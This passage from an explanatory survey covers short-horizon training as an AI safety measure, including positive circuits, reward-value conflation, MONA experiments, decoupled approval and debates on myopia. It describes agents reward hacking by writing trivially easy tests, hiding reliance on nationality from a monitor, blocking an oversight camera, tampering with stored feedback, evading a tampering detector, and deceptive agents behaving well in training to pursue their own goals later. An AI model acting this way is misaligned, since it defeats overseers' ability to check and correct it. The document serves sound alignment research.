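Jiang and colleagues tested this on 1,000 randomly generated worlds of that size, judging every plan at γ = 0.99. The planners learned from between 5 and 50 trials of ten steps each. On average, they did best when they planned with a γ between 0.4 and 0.65, and the best value rose with the number of trials. The sampling method UCT showed a similar pattern on the RockSample benchmark when its depth had a hard limit. An intermediate limit gave the best results, and the best limit increased as the number of simulated runs rose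 from 5,000 to 100,000. *Learning to Combat Compounding-Error in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2019) sets a separate planning horizon for each state, based on how inaccurate the model is around it.

The performance benefit of planning less far ahead disappears as the agent's model of the world improves. With an accurate model, a shorter horizon saves computation but cannot improve the plan and may make it worse. *On Structural Properties of MDPs that Bound Loss Due to Shallow Planning*, by Jiang, Singh and Tewari, identifies features of a task that limit this loss. A developer who shortens the horizon purely for performance will therefore have reason to lengthen it as the agent gets more capable, which is when the safety argument for a short horizon matters most.

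### Feedback that already looks ahead

Human feedback is another reason to use short horizons. When people approve of an action, they are often judging where it will lead. If training adds up their approval over many steps, it counts the same future success repeatedly.

Suppose an agent is next to its goal. The overseer gives it 0.9 for every step it waits there, because success looks close, and 1 for finishing, which ends the run. At γ = 0, the agent compares 1 with 0.9 and finishes. At γ = 0.9, waiting forever is worth 0.9/(1 − 0.9) = 9, so it never finishes. The same happens at any γ above 0.1. To get the agent to finish, the overseer would have to give it more than 9 for finishing at γ = 0.9, and more than 90 at γ = 0.99.

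Knox and Stone call this the positive circuits problem, after loops of behaviour that earn more approval than disapproval each time round. They first described it in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Reward*. It arises easily because people tend to give more positive than negative reward. In data from two earlier experiments, 45 of 46 trainers did so, including several whose Tetris programs could barely clear a line.

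Knox and Stone measured the effect in the mountain car task, in which a car must rock back and forth between two hills to reach the top of one. They built 19 models of human reward, each from one trainer's feedback, and trained agents on each model at various discount factors. At γ = 1, all 19 models led to the worst possible performance, and at γ = 0.99, 18 did. The agents collected more predicted reward as they got worse at the task. However, the trainers had originally taught agents with γ = 0 and may have adapted their feedback to that.

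A second experiment avoided this problem by having people train agents that already used the discount factor (γ) being tested. They taught a simulated robot to find water in a grid of 30 cells, using one key for reward and another for punishment. Agents with γ = 0 succeeded significantly more often than those with γ = 0.9 or 1, but the difference between 0 and 0.7 was not significant. Each group had only 7 to 10 trainers. About 87% of trainers created at least one positive circuit. At γ = 0.99 and above, most trainers switched to mainly punishing the agent, but success rates still fell as γ rose.

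Knox and Stone also found a fix that did not require a short horizon. They ran a version in which reaching the water sent the robot back to the start and later rewards continued to count. The agent no longer lost future approval by finishing, and agents generally did well at every γ below 1. A high γ even had an advantage: at γ = 0.99, a trainer could convey where the goal was instead of every step towards it, so the agent coped better when the environment changed. The fix was less reliable for agents that mainly updated their estimates for nearby states and so planned less well.

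Restarting the task also fails when the goal is slow to reach again. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, analyse this case. They distinguish the reward r of a state, which is how good it is in itself, from its value V*, which also includes how much reward it is likely to lead to. A learned reward r̂ conflates the two if, apart from a change of scale and an added constant,

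r̂ = (1 − w)·r + w·V*

where w, the degree of conflation, is greater than 0 and at most 1.

Their example has three states. In the common state the reward is 0, and each attempt to leave succeeds with a small probability ε. Success leads to a stepping stone, where the reward is −1. From there the agent can stay or move on to the goal, which gives a reward of M and then returns the agent to the common state.

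With M = 101 and ε = 1/98, a round trip lasts 100 steps on average and earns 100, so the best policy earns 1 per step. The common state has a value of 0, the stepping stone 98 and the goal 100. If value makes up only 3% of the learned reward, the learned reward for the stepping stone is about +2 instead of −1. An agent that maximises its long-run average learned reward will then stay there for good, since round trips earn only about 1.03 per step. Its true reward is −1 per step, the worst possible. This happens once w, the share of value in the learned reward, is just over 2%. Marklund and colleagues prove that any degree of conflation, however small, has the same result if M is large enough and ε small enough.

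They consider only agents that maximise the long-run average. The next table adds an agent with γ = 0 that gets credit for the state each action leads to.

| Learned reward | At γ = 0 | Maximising the long-run average |
|---|---|---|
| True reward only | Stays in the common state (0 per step) | Makes round trips (+1 per step) |
| 97% reward, 3% value | Makes round trips (+1 per step) | Stays on the stepping stone (−1 per step) |
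| Value only | Makes round trips (+1 per step) | Stays on the stepping stone (−1 per step) |

How far ahead an agent should look depends on what its rewards measure. It needs to look far ahead if they reflect only final results, but only one step ahead if they already reflect what each step will lead to.

Conflation can arise from a common way of learning rewards, in which people choose between short clips of behaviour. The standard method assumes that people choose the clip with more reward. Marklund and colleagues prove that if people also consider how promising the final state looks, and each clip shows a single step, the learned reward equals the value plus a constant. Something similar seems to have happened in the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge, where an agent trained on a learned reward climbed a ladder on the way to a key and then stayed on the top rung indefinitely.

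The theorem about slight conflation covers only the three-state example, and its authors doubt that learned rewards in real settings will fit their formula exactly. They expect problems wherever valuable outcomes are hard to repeat and promising intermediate states are easy to repeat. In one of their examples, an overseer wants an agent to shut down. If the agent earns approval for steps towards shutdown, it has a reason to keep taking such steps without ever shutting down.

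Another possible remedy is to learn reward and value separately. *Reward Learning* (Van Roy, 2025) describes a model that explains people's choices by the reward within a clip plus the value of its final state, and estimates both from the same data. An agent could then maximise the reward alone over a long horizon. But Marklund and colleagues warn that a perfect separation may be too difficult, and in their example a small error in the separation is enough to defeat the remedy.

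### What a short horizon costs

In chess, a natural reward is 1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 for everything before that. A program trained on this reward with γ = 0 learns only about the last move. With γ = 0.9, the first of 100 moves gets about 1/34,000 as much credit as the last. The same difficulty arises in any task where results come long after the effort, such as debugging a large program or running a series of experiments.

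Developers also have a practical reason to reward final results. When they train language models to write software, they often check whether the finished code passes its tests and credit all the steps that produced it. This takes much less work than having people judge hundreds of intermediate steps, and nobody needs to know in advance which steps are best. The agent may also find methods its trainers would not have thought of, as AlphaGo did with its 37th move.

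A trainer who uses γ = 0 has to supply all of this knowledge. As Knox and Stone put it, the trainer must "micromanage" the agent, because immediate rewards can teach it what to do in each situation but not what the goal is. If the usual route is blocked, the agent gets stuck because it doesn't know the goal and so can't look for another way to reach it. A short horizon therefore suits tasks in which people can recognise a good step. Farquhar and colleagues build their training method on this condition, as the next section explains.

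### A proposal to restrict long-term planning agents

If long horizons are both dangerous and profitable, developers may not give them up voluntarily. *Regulating advanced artificial agents* (Cohen, Kolt and colleagues, *Science*, 2024) therefore proposes legal limits. Michael Cohen also led the work on BoMAI, and his co-authors on the article include the computer scientists Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell. They argue that long-term planning agents in general, not just those that use reinforcement learning, have an incentive to deceive people and escape their control. They also think that tests are unlikely to reveal these tendencies in a sufficiently capable agent, because it could foresee what would happen if it failed.

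Cohen and colleagues mainly recommend that governments should not permit developers to build sufficiently capable long-term planning agents, and should strictly control the resources needed to build them. They also call for mandatory reporting. The restriction is narrower than a ban on all planning. A chess program plans many moves ahead, but it has no information about its overseers and so presumably is not "sufficiently capable".

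The most obvious difficulty is deciding what counts as long-term. A regulator could not simply set a maximum γ, because the same value can cover very different lengths of time. At γ = 0.998, the effective horizon is 500 steps, which is 2.5 seconds for a controller that acts every 5 milliseconds and well over a year for a program that makes one decision a day. A limit in hours or days would avoid this problem, but a regulator could not determine an agent's goal horizon from its training settings. Developers could also get around a limit on training by repeatedly running a short-horizon model to carry out the next item in a written plan. Whether the combination counts as a long-term planning agent depends on whether the law applies to the model or to the whole system.

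The proposal also has a drawback, since a restriction would rule out agents that many companies want for long projects. How much this matters depends partly on whether tests are as uninformative as Cohen and colleagues believe. Trained agents are imperfect, and weaker ones may show signs of deception in tests before stronger ones learn to hide it. But an overseer who relies on such signs has to be confident of seeing them before an agent becomes too capable to control.

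Existing law has mostly used other measures. The European Union's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ computing operations, regardless of how far ahead the model plans. Osogami's *Position* (2025) shares the concern about catastrophic risks but argues that regulators should look at the sequences of actions an agent carries out autonomously instead of the computing power used to train it. Regulators could probably observe these sequences more easily than planning, because they can see from a log how long an agent has acted without a human check. But an agent with a short log may still be planning far ahead, since it can take a single action, such as sending a persuasive email, for a result it expects years later.

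## Letting the overseer supply the foresight

With γ = 0, an agent is trained only on the immediate reward for each step, so any foresight it learns has to come from whoever gives that reward. In 2014 the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano proposed approval-directed agents, which rely on an overseer's judgement in this way. Farquhar and colleagues at Google DeepMind later combined the idea with a short optimisation horizon in MONA (Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval).

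### Approval-directed agents

A goal-directed agent takes the action it expects to have the best outcome. An approval-directed agent estimates how highly its overseer would rate each action after long thought, and takes the one with the highest expected rating. In chess, it plays the move its overseer would consider best, even if it has found a better one.

The agent's decisions are therefore limited by the weaker of the two, since an action has to look good to both. Christiano accepted this limit because he expected such agents to fail more gently. If the overseer rates actions carelessly, the agent acts carelessly, and people will probably notice. An agent with a badly specified goal, by contrast, may pursue it skilfully and hide the problem from anyone who would correct it.

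The overseer's ratings have to show how much better one action is than another. Suppose an agent thinks a bridge has a 1% chance of collapsing and expects the overseer to know whether it will. If the overseer rates the best action 1 and all others 0, crossing has an expected rating of 0.99 and a detour 0.01, so the agent crosses. If the overseer instead gives 1 for a safe crossing, 0.995 for the detour and 0 for a collapse, the agent takes the detour, because the expected rating for crossing is still 0.99.

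As agents improve, they need more capable overseers. Arbital's *Approval-directed bootstrapping* suggests building these in stages. An overseer that thinks for a long time can judge an agent slightly smarter than itself, and that agent can then help oversee a slightly smarter one. The overseer can also consult the agent while rating its proposals, although this assumes the agent's advice is honest.

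A strong enough search for highly rated actions may also find one whose description manipulates the overseer. Searching over single small actions instead of long sequences leaves less room for this but does not rule it out.

### How MONA trains an agent

In MONA, the overseer's feedback on each step t combines an immediate reward r(t), for what the action achieves at once, with an approval A(t), the overseer's estimate of how much the action improves prospects for the rest of the task. Farquhar and colleagues also describe an M-step version that lies between MONA and ordinary training.

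| Method | What training maximises for the action at step t |
|---|---|
| Ordinary training | r(t) + γ·r(t+1) + γ²·r(t+2) + … until the episode ends |
| M-step version | r(t) + γ·r(t+1) + … + γ^(M−1)·r(t+M−1) + A(t+M−1) |
| MONA (M = 1) | r(t) + A(t) |

MONA needs little new software. After the agent has completed some episodes, a program splits them into one-step episodes, adds the overseer's approval to each reward, and runs a standard learning algorithm on the result.

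In the earlier example, an agent loosens its own tests, which loses it 1 now for a recorded gain of 5 later. Ordinary training with a long horizon teaches the agent to do this unless the overseer notices the problem and penalises it. Under MONA, the later 5 does not count. If the overseer sees no benefit in looser tests and gives an approval of 0, the action is worth −1, so the agent doesn't learn it even if the overseer never recognises it as cheating.

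This protection covers only plans that lower the agent's reward now and raise it later. Skipping the backup raises reward immediately, so there the overseer still has to foresee the harm. The overseer can also approve of a hack by mistake. If it mistakes the looser tests for a useful cleanup and gives an approval of 2, the agent learns to loosen them. If a step lowers reward by 1 now and brings a real benefit that the overseer cannot foresee, the agent never learns to take it.

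Rewarding every step is not enough to get this effect. Under process supervision, people or programs grade each of an agent's steps, but the usual algorithms still credit each step with later rewards. The agent then learns to take steps that look good and also set up a high final score.

How well a MONA agent performs depends on the approval. Farquhar and colleagues prove that if the approval equals the reward an expert would collect after the agent's action, the trained agent earns at least as much as the expert. If the approval equals the reward that the best possible policy would collect, MONA finds an optimal policy. But these results measure success by the recorded reward. If that reward is faulty and the approval predicts it perfectly, the agent will still exploit the fault. The approval therefore has to estimate what the overseer wants, which may differ from what the grading system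 will record.

### What the agent still has a reason to influence

MONA's main theoretical result concerns control incentives. An agent has a control incentive on a quantity if it could get more reward by controlling that quantity directly. Researchers find these incentives by drawing a diagram with an arrow from each thing to whatever it affects. A decision gives the agent a control incentive on X when a path of arrows leads from the decision through X to a reward that decision is trained to maximise.

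In ordinary training, an action affects the present state, which affects the next state, and so on to the end of the episode. Each state produces a reward that is credited to the original action. The agent therefore has a control incentive on all these states and rewards, including the state of the tests, sensors and people that will determine its later rewards.

MONA trains the agent only on the present reward and approval. Farquhar and colleagues prove that the agent has a control incentive on the present state, reward and approval, but not on any later state or reward. The agent's action may still change later states, but training gives it no credit for what follows from those changes.

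An agent still has a serious incentive to influence the present approval, because it can earn more by making an action look better than it is, for instance by persuading a human rater that the action will turn out well. The theorem also describes only what training rewards, so it does not rule out an agent acquiring longer-term goals in some other way.

The incentives are harder to analyse in the M-step version. If M is 3, the first action gets credit for two later steps. But the agent's behaviour at those steps is shaped by rewards that come later still, so rewards outside the first action's window can indirectly influence that action. Farquhar and colleagues expect this version to be less dangerous than ordinary training, but they have no proof.

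### Three experiments

Farquhar and colleagues compared MONA with ordinary training on two tasks for language models and one in a grid world. In both language tasks, the agent was Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash and each episode had two steps. The overseer's grade for the first step served as the approval, and both training methods used the same grades.

#### Writing tests and then code

In the programming task, the agent writes ten tests for a problem and then writes code to solve it. Another copy of the model grades the tests for validity and correctness, but not for how much of the problem they cover. The reward for the code depends on how many of the agent's own tests the code passes, and is weighted ten times as heavily as the reward for the tests.

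The agent can cheat in this set-up. If the problem is to decide whether a triangle is isosceles, the agent could write ten correct tests that all use isosceles triangles, and a program that always answers "true" would pass them. Ordinary training taught the agent to write correct but far too easy tests. Its measured reward rose, but its code did badly on a separate set of good tests. The MONA agent had a lower measured reward and wrote better code. Farquhar and colleagues ran each method ten times and confirmed that the MONA agents also tried the cheating strategy during training but did not learn it.

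The task is somewhat artificial. The model was already well trained at programming, so the researchers told it to act as a bad programmer to leave room for improvement. They acknowledge that this probably affected what the agent tried and learned.

#### Deciding on loans

The second task uses invented loan applications. The agent first rewrites an application without the applicant's nationality, then accepts or rejects it using only the rewritten version. A monitor penalises any mention of nationality in that version. By design, the applicant's cash flow predicts the right answer 70% of the time and nationality predicts it 100%. The reward is 1 for a right answer and −1 for a wrong one, so an agent that ignores nationality can average at most 0.4.

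Agents trained the ordinary way scored above that limit and almost never triggered the monitor. When the researchers changed only the nationality on the applications, these agents' performance fell sharply, which shows that their decisions depended on nationality. MONA agents scored close to 0.4, and the change did not affect them. The researchers ran each method five times.

#### Blocking a camera

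The third task tests longer plans. An agent moves around a 4-by-4 grid with two boxes and a hole. It earns 1 for each box it pushes into the hole and loses 0.01 per step. A camera monitors the hole and ends the episode when it detects a box going in, so the agent should deliver only one. But if the agent first pushes a box in front of the camera, it can deliver both. Twenty extra steps reduce its reward by only 0.2, much less than the 1 it earns for the second box.

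The researchers calculated ideal approval from a policy that delivers one box as intended. They then added random noise to imitate an overseer with poor foresight and varied the optimisation horizon from one step to the whole episode.

| Optimisation horizon | Usual result | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Too short for the quality of the approval | The agent fails to deliver a box | The reward for a box lies too far away, and the approval is too noisy to lead the agent to it |
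| Intermediate | The agent delivers one box, as intended | The agent gets credit for delivering the first box but not for the longer plan that delivers both |
| Long | The agent blocks the camera and delivers both boxes | The longer plan now gets credit too |

With accurate approval, the agent behaved as intended with a horizon of one step. As noise in the approval grew, the agent needed a longer horizon to do the task, but even with a lot of noise, some horizons gave good performance without hacking. When the noise had a standard deviation of 0.9, almost as large as the reward for a box, agents hacked more than they did without approval, though agents without approval needed a longer horizon to complete the task.

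The size of the safe range depends on how complicated the hack is. In a variant with four partly transparent boxes, the agent needed one, two or three of them to block the camera. The more boxes it needed, the longer the horizon could be before hacking appeared. A designer who has not thought of the hack cannot know how many steps it takes, so must choose a cautious horizon.

Besides keeping agents from discovering the hack, MONA removed it from agents that had already learned it. Some neural-network agents started with a policy that always blocked the camera, and MONA training changed their behaviour to the intended one.

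#### An inconclusive test

A fourth experiment gave no useful comparison. Two agents bid against each other in a series of auctions, each with a private limit on what it should pay. The researchers guaranteed that each agent would have the higher limit in half the auctions. They expected ordinary training to produce collusion, with the agents taking turns to win at very low prices, and MONA to produce competition. The agents in ordinary training tried to collude but eventually went back to bidding up to their limits, as the MONA agents did, so there was no hack for MONA to prevent. Farquhar and colleagues attribute this to the difficulty of training two agents at once over long episodes.

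Together these results show that changing the optimisation horizon while keeping the rewards the same can determine whether an agent hacks or behaves as intended. They are weaker evidence of how often this would happen elsewhere, because the researchers designed the tasks to make hacking easy to learn and see, and the language models took only two steps.

### Why approval must not depend on results

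Checking how an action turns out before approving it can undo MONA's protection. Farquhar and colleagues tried this in the loan task. After the agent rewrote an application, a frozen copy of the model, which training no longer changed, made the decision. They then used the reward for that decision as the approval for the rewriting.

Because the frozen model made the later decisions, the agent could not coordinate with itself across steps. But it could learn what made the frozen model decide correctly, and the decisions came to depend on nationality again. The approval now measured the faulty final reward, so maximising it one step at a time still exploited the fault. This did not happen when a language model judged the rewritten application without seeing the result.

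Approval can depend on results to different degrees. Farquhar and colleagues list six ways to construct it, ordered roughly from safest to least safe.

| How the overseer arrives at the approval | Main drawback |
|---|---|
| It predicts how it would finish the task itself and judges whether the action helps | The agent can learn only plans that the overseer could carry out |
| It predicts how useful the action will be if the agent carries on | The overseer may misjudge the action |
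| It asks a better predictor, such as a research team or a prediction market | The predictor may foresee a high reward without mentioning that it comes from a hack |
| It finishes the task itself, in a simulator or in reality, and uses the reward it gets | The agent may steer the overseer into completing a hack unknowingly |
| It lets the agent finish the task in a simulator and judges the result | The agent can learn any hack that works in the simulator |
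| It lets the agent finish the real task and gives each step the credit that ordinary training would | This is ordinary training under another name |

Farquhar and colleagues expect the second method to be the right choice in many cases, and they used it in their main experiments. It allows more than the first method because judging a plan is usually easier than devising one and carrying it out. The loan experiment with the frozen model illustrates the danger of the fourth method.

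The overseer can put a lot of work into a prediction by asking the agent to explain its action, commissioning research or holding a debate between models. Explanations help the overseer approve good ideas it would not have thought of, but they also give the agent another way to make a bad action look good.

It may be acceptable for the overseer to see a very short stretch of an action's consequences. For agents that operate a computer, Farquhar and colleagues suggest showing the overseer the screen that appears directly after each action. Suppose an agent booking a restaurant table clicks on "Menu" by mistake and the overseer approves. Both can see the error on the next screen, and the overseer can then approve of going back. The agent would be somewhat inefficient but still useful. This seems safe only if an action cannot do much harm, or corrupt what the overseer sees, before that screen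 appears.

### Judging a different action from the one taken

MONA leaves the agent with an incentive to influence its present approval. The agent could do this by tampering with the feedback, for example by taking an action that changes the score before it is recorded. An earlier paper, *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval* (Uesato, Kumar and colleagues, 2020), offers a remedy for some cases of this. At each step, the agent chooses two actions independently of each other. It carries out one and asks the overseer to rate the other, and training reinforces only the rated action.

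Suppose an agent can work, which deserves a rating of 1, or press a button, which deserves 0 but adds 10 to the next rating. At first it chooses each half the time.

| Action | Average rating if the overseer rates the action taken | Average rating if the overseer rates a separately chosen action |
|---|---|---|
| Work | 1 | 1 + 5 = 6 |
| Press the button | 0 + 10 = 10 | 0 + 5 = 5 |

When the overseer rates the action taken, pressing the button scores 9 higher than working. When the overseer rates a separate action instead, each action gets the extra 10 half the time, which adds 5 to both averages and leaves work ahead by 1. Uesato and colleagues prove that this method works whenever tampering shifts all ratings in a given state by the same amount.

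Uesato and colleagues doubt that real tampering always meets this condition. If pressing the button adds 10 only to ratings of button-pressing, the average rating is 1 for work and 5 for button-pressing, so the agent learns to press the button. But if the agent starts out pressing it only 1% of the time, the average rating for button-pressing is 0.1, and training still favours work. They suspect that decoupling may often succeed for this reason, provided such actions are rare enough at the start.

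The test used a simulated 3D world where the agent collects apples. The world stores the agent's feedback as the distance between two blocks, which the agent can push. The table shows how often the score from the blocks was badly wrong and how many points the agent actually earned.

| Training | Episodes with tampering | Average true reward |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, with rewards read from the blocks | 78% | 1.0 |
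| The same, with a penalty from a tampering detector | 84% | 1.2 |
| Approval of the action taken | 18% | 13.4 |
| Approval of a separately chosen action | 6% | 13.7 |
| Ordinary, with rewards the agent cannot change | 6% | 14.8 |

The last agent had nothing to gain from moving the blocks, so 6% is roughly the rate at which agents disturb them without any incentive. Separating the two actions brought tampering down to that level. With a different learning algorithm, Q-learning, tampering fell only from 26% to 12%.

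The fall from 78% to 18% has more than one cause. Agents trained on approval had a short horizon, but they also had better guidance, because their approval came from a network that had already learned the task from reliable rewards. Their behaviour does fit the theory of short horizons, since they tampered when the blocks lay on their way to the apples but did not seek the blocks out. Uesato and colleagues conclude that a short horizon may be enough by itself if every opportunity to tamper lies far from the agent's normal route.

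A good monitor can fail once an agent trains against it. The detector caught every tampering episode when the researchers tested it on a separate agent, but the agent it penalised during training eventually tampered in 46% of episodes without setting it off.

Decoupling makes the overseer's job harder, since the overseer has to rate actions whose results nobody will see. Decoupling also offers little protection against a proposal that misleads the overseer, because the false impression raises only that proposal's rating.

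### An overseer that learns to approve

In the camera experiment, the approval came from a policy that already had the right answer, whereas a real overseer would have to learn what to approve. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) examines what happens when a simple learned model supplies the approval instead.

Heath first read the hacking rates from results that Farquhar and colleagues had released, so these figures are not an independent replication of the neural-network runs. Ordinary training ended with 91.5% hacking and 7.7% intended behaviour, while MONA with ideal approval ended with no hacking and 99.9% intended behaviour. Heath did reproduce the simpler version of the experiment, which stores its values in a table.

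The learned overseer consists of two classifiers. One estimates the probability that an action belongs to the intended behaviour, and the other estimates the probability that it belongs to a hack. The approval is the first probability minus the second. In the best run with a learned overseer, the agent never hacked but showed the intended behaviour only 11.9% of the time.

These runs are weak evidence that learned approval is safe. They lasted between 768 and 3,072 training steps, compared with about a million in the original experiment, and Heath ran most configurations only once. An agent that rarely delivers one box has little chance of learning the longer plan that delivers two. More training might have produced competent agents, hacking, or both. Heath makes the same point and asks whether MONA prevented hacking or the overseer was too weak to teach the agent anything.

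One of the classifiers also learned from examples of the hack, an advantage that MONA is meant to work without. An overseer would have no examples of a hack that nobody has thought of. A more informative test would train the classifier only on intended behaviour and give the agent the full million steps.

### What MONA gives up

MONA does not prevent hacks that take only one step. For example, a chatbot can earn a high rating by flattering its user in a single reply. In the programming task, Farquhar and colleagues found that agents sometimes wrote code that checked for each test and returned the expected answer, without solving the problem. They discouraged this by penalising long programs. They argue that single-step hacks are easier to spot than multi-step plans, because an agent has fewer ways to undermine the evaluation with one action and is less likely to reach situations that people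 have never seen.

That argument depends on the size of a step. In Farquhar and colleagues' definition, a step ends when the agent receives a reward or a response it could react to. For a programming agent, a step could be one command or an entire program. If a step is a month-long project, the agent can carry out a complicated hack within it, and MONA offers no protection. The designer should therefore choose a step that the overseer can evaluate accurately and that is too small to do unacceptable damage. Nobody knows how small that is for a far more capable agent, which might be able to do such damage with a single message.

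Shorter steps also require more judgements, and in a long task a person cannot read the full history before each one. An automated overseer can keep up, but someone has to verify that its approvals are reliable.

The other main drawback is that the agent can miss good strategies that no overseer can foresee. Farquhar and colleagues say that MONA would have made AlphaGo's 37th move difficult or impossible to learn. An expert judging the move at the time would have rated it low, and the eventual win would not have counted toward its reward. In Go this would be a pure loss, but the trade-off looks better when the recorded reward may be faulty.

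MONA agents can still do better than their overseers. They may work faster or on a larger scale, and may think of a good step that the overseer recognises only after seeing it. In both language tasks, the agents' true performance rose during MONA training. The loan task is the better evidence because the agent and its monitor were the same model and only the agent improved. But the agent also learned from whether its decisions were correct, so the monitor's judgement cannot account for all of the improvement.

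In 2025 Farquhar and colleagues advised developers not to use MONA on the systems of the time. They recommended better monitoring first, because they thought people could still detect most reward hacking and correct it before it did serious harm. They made an exception for cases where even a few disguised failures would be intolerable and the monitor might miss some. In those cases, they warned, ordinary training against a weak monitor acts like a weak antibiotic, removing the failures the monitor catches and leaving those it misses. Under MONA, an agent gains nothing by disguising an action unless the disguised version looks more useful to the overseer.

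Even a perfectly trained MONA agent can carry out a hack that takes many steps if each step happens to earn high approval on its own. For example, an overseer might approve of simpler tests because they run faster, and later approve of code because it passes them. Farquhar and colleagues think an agent is much less likely to find such a hack by accident than when training rewards it for searching for one, but they could not prove a general limit on the hacks that remain.

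## Why short-horizon training may not produce a short-sighted agent

Farquhar and colleagues' proof covers what MONA rewards, not what the trained network computes. Researchers therefore distinguish myopic training, which reinforces each action only by its immediate or near-term reward, from myopic cognition, which gives no weight to anything after the present step or episode. Two models can earn identical rewards throughout training even if one would give up reward today for a gain next month, as long as that choice never arises.

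### Turning approval into a long-term reward

In 2020 the AI safety researcher Richard Ngo argued that myopic training makes no inherent difference to whether an agent plans ahead. Let M(s, a) be the overseer's approval of action a in state s. A myopic learner takes the action with the highest M. Now give a far-sighted learner, with discount factor γ, this reward instead:

R(s, a, s′) = M(s, a) − γ · max M(s′, a′)

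Here s′ is the next state, and the maximum is taken over the actions a′ available there. The subtracted term cancels the far-sighted learner's expected return from the next state, so its total for each action is M(s, a). The two learners therefore have the same best policy.

Suppose a task has two steps and γ is 0.9. At the first step, the overseer gives 8 for making a backup and 5 for skipping it. At the second, the best available action earns 10 if there is a backup and 6 if there isn't.

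| First action | Approval | Equivalent reward | Far-sighted learner's total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Make the backup | 8 | 8 − 0.9 × 10 = −1 | −1 + 0.9 × 10 = 8 |
| Skip it | 5 | 5 − 0.9 × 6 = −0.4 | −0.4 + 0.9 × 6 = 5 |

The immediate reward is now slightly higher for skipping the backup, but the far-sighted learner still makes it. The conversion also works in the other direction, as when ideal approval leads MONA to an optimal policy. In both cases, the agent succeeds by estimating M well. If M depends on what will happen next month, one way to estimate it is to predict what will happen then.

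So myopic training can produce a long lookahead depth. It doesn't necessarily produce a long goal horizon, because an agent may think about next month only to predict today's approval.

The equivalence fails if the agent can change its own feedback. If an action available at a particular step raises the score, far-sighted training teaches the agent to seek out that step, while myopic training teaches it only to take the action once it is there. Ngo gave this little weight because he thought that, with basic precautions, an agent is very unlikely to discover by accident how to tamper with its training. He reasoned that an agent that tampers must already have intended to, so the goal should be to prevent that intention. Uesato and colleagues trained apple-collecting agents that did discover tampering by accident, although the researchers had left the blocks that stored the score within the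 agents' reach.

### Are small errors in approval safer than small errors in reward?

Rohin Shah, another AI safety researcher, agreed that myopic training probably won't produce myopic cognition, but defended myopic training on different grounds. He argued that a small error in a reward function can make a catastrophic policy the best one, while a small error in approval is unlikely to. If the reward is the number of berries collected, a capable enough agent might do best by taking over the world to grow berries, and the reward would not penalize the takeover. An overseer who rates each action would disapprove of it, even if their ratings of ordinary berry-picking were somewhat off. Shah also pointed to a boat-racing program that learned to go round in circles collecting points, which a person rating its actions would not have approved of.

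Ngo replied that this compares a sensible approval function with a careless reward function. An overseer training an agent to be good at collecting berries has to approve of actions to the extent that they lead to more berries, and gaining power often does. An overseer who would notice a takeover and disapprove could just as well subtract reward for it.

Ngo also doubted that approval prevents manipulation. Suppose an agent writes a novel one paragraph at a time, and its plan for the book includes propaganda in favour of AI. To rate the first paragraph, the overseer has to predict the rest of the book. If it predicts enough detail to tell whether the book will sell, it has in effect read the propaganda and may be swayed by it. If it can't predict that much detail, it also can't reward the opening of an honest novel when the value of that opening depends on such details. Ngo thought engineering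 would demand even more exact predictions than persuasion, since someone has to approve each bolt of a rocket long before the launch.

Shah and Ngo eventually traced their disagreement to how overseers judge actions. Shah thought an overseer more capable than the agent, such as a person with AI assistance, could often recognise a good action without estimating its results, much as people mostly act on habits and rules of thumb. He accepted that a less capable overseer would probably have to judge by consequences. Ngo expected that any approval good enough to train a competitive agent would amount to predicting consequences, in which case the overseer might as well wait and observe them.

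The later MONA experiments partly support each of them. Shortening the optimisation horizon was enough to prevent the hacks, a larger benefit than Ngo expected. But in the loan task, the protection failed once approval depended on results, as his argument would predict.

### A button that costs the next episode

Even an agent that cares only about the present episode might act as if it cared about later ones. *Open Problems with Myopia* (2021) illustrates this with a button. Pressing it gives the agent +1 in this episode and −10 in the next, and not pressing it gives 0. The designers want the agent to press it, because refusing means giving up reward now for more reward later. A deceptive agent makes the same kind of trade when it behaves well in training so that it can pursue its own goals afterwards.

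A myopic agent presses, because pressing earns it 1 rather than 0 and the −10 falls in the next agent's episode. It can't change what its predecessor did. If all the agents reason this way, every agent after the first ends up with 1 − 10 = −9, when they could all have had 0 by not pressing.

The agents in successive episodes are copies of one model, however, so their decisions are likely to match. An agent may then treat its own choice as evidence of what its predecessor chose:

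value of pressing = 1 − 10 × P(predecessor pressed, given that I press)

value of refraining = −10 × P(predecessor pressed, given that I refrain)

The agent refrains if the two probabilities differ by more than 0.1. For perfect copies they differ by 1, and refraining is better by 9. The agent refrains because of what its choice implies about an episode that is already over, not because its goal horizon has changed. An agent that counts only what its action causes would still press.

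Uncertainty can have the same result. Suppose the −10 falls on every agent after episode 1,000, and the agent doesn't know which episode it is in. If it assigns probability q to being past episode 1,000, it values pressing at 1 − 10q, so it refrains when q is above 10%. A model that can't tell whether it is in training or in use faces a similar calculation.

*Open Problems with Myopia* suggests giving agents a deliberately "dumb" decision theory, so that they would always betray their own copies and never doubt which episode they are in. But an agent that counts only causal effects loses out in many such situations, so it has a reason to turn itself into an agent that cooperates. Myopic cognition would not be enough by itself either, because an agent whose only goal is never to press the button cares only about the present step and still refuses to press it.

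### Hidden incentives in the training set-up

Links between episodes can affect training even if the agent never reasons about them. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) presents simple tests for this. It defines an incentive as hidden if a learner would act on it no more often than chance, even with unlimited capacity and training. In each test, the learner can do well in the intended way or in an unintended way, by changing its own future inputs. It passes if it ignores the unintended way.

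In one test, the learner predicts two random numbers that each average 0, and its loss is the squared error. Predicting 0 for both minimizes the expected loss in the current round. But if the learner predicts more than 0.5 for the second number, the first number will be exactly 0 in the next round. Predicting just over 0.5 raises the current round's expected loss by about 0.25 and lowers the next round's by the variance of the first number, so over many rounds it reduces the total loss whenever that variance exceeds 0.25.

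In the other test, which has the same structure as the button test, an agent plays the prisoner's dilemma against its own past self. Defecting earns more in the current round, but cooperating improves the next one. An agent trained with γ = 0 should defect every time.

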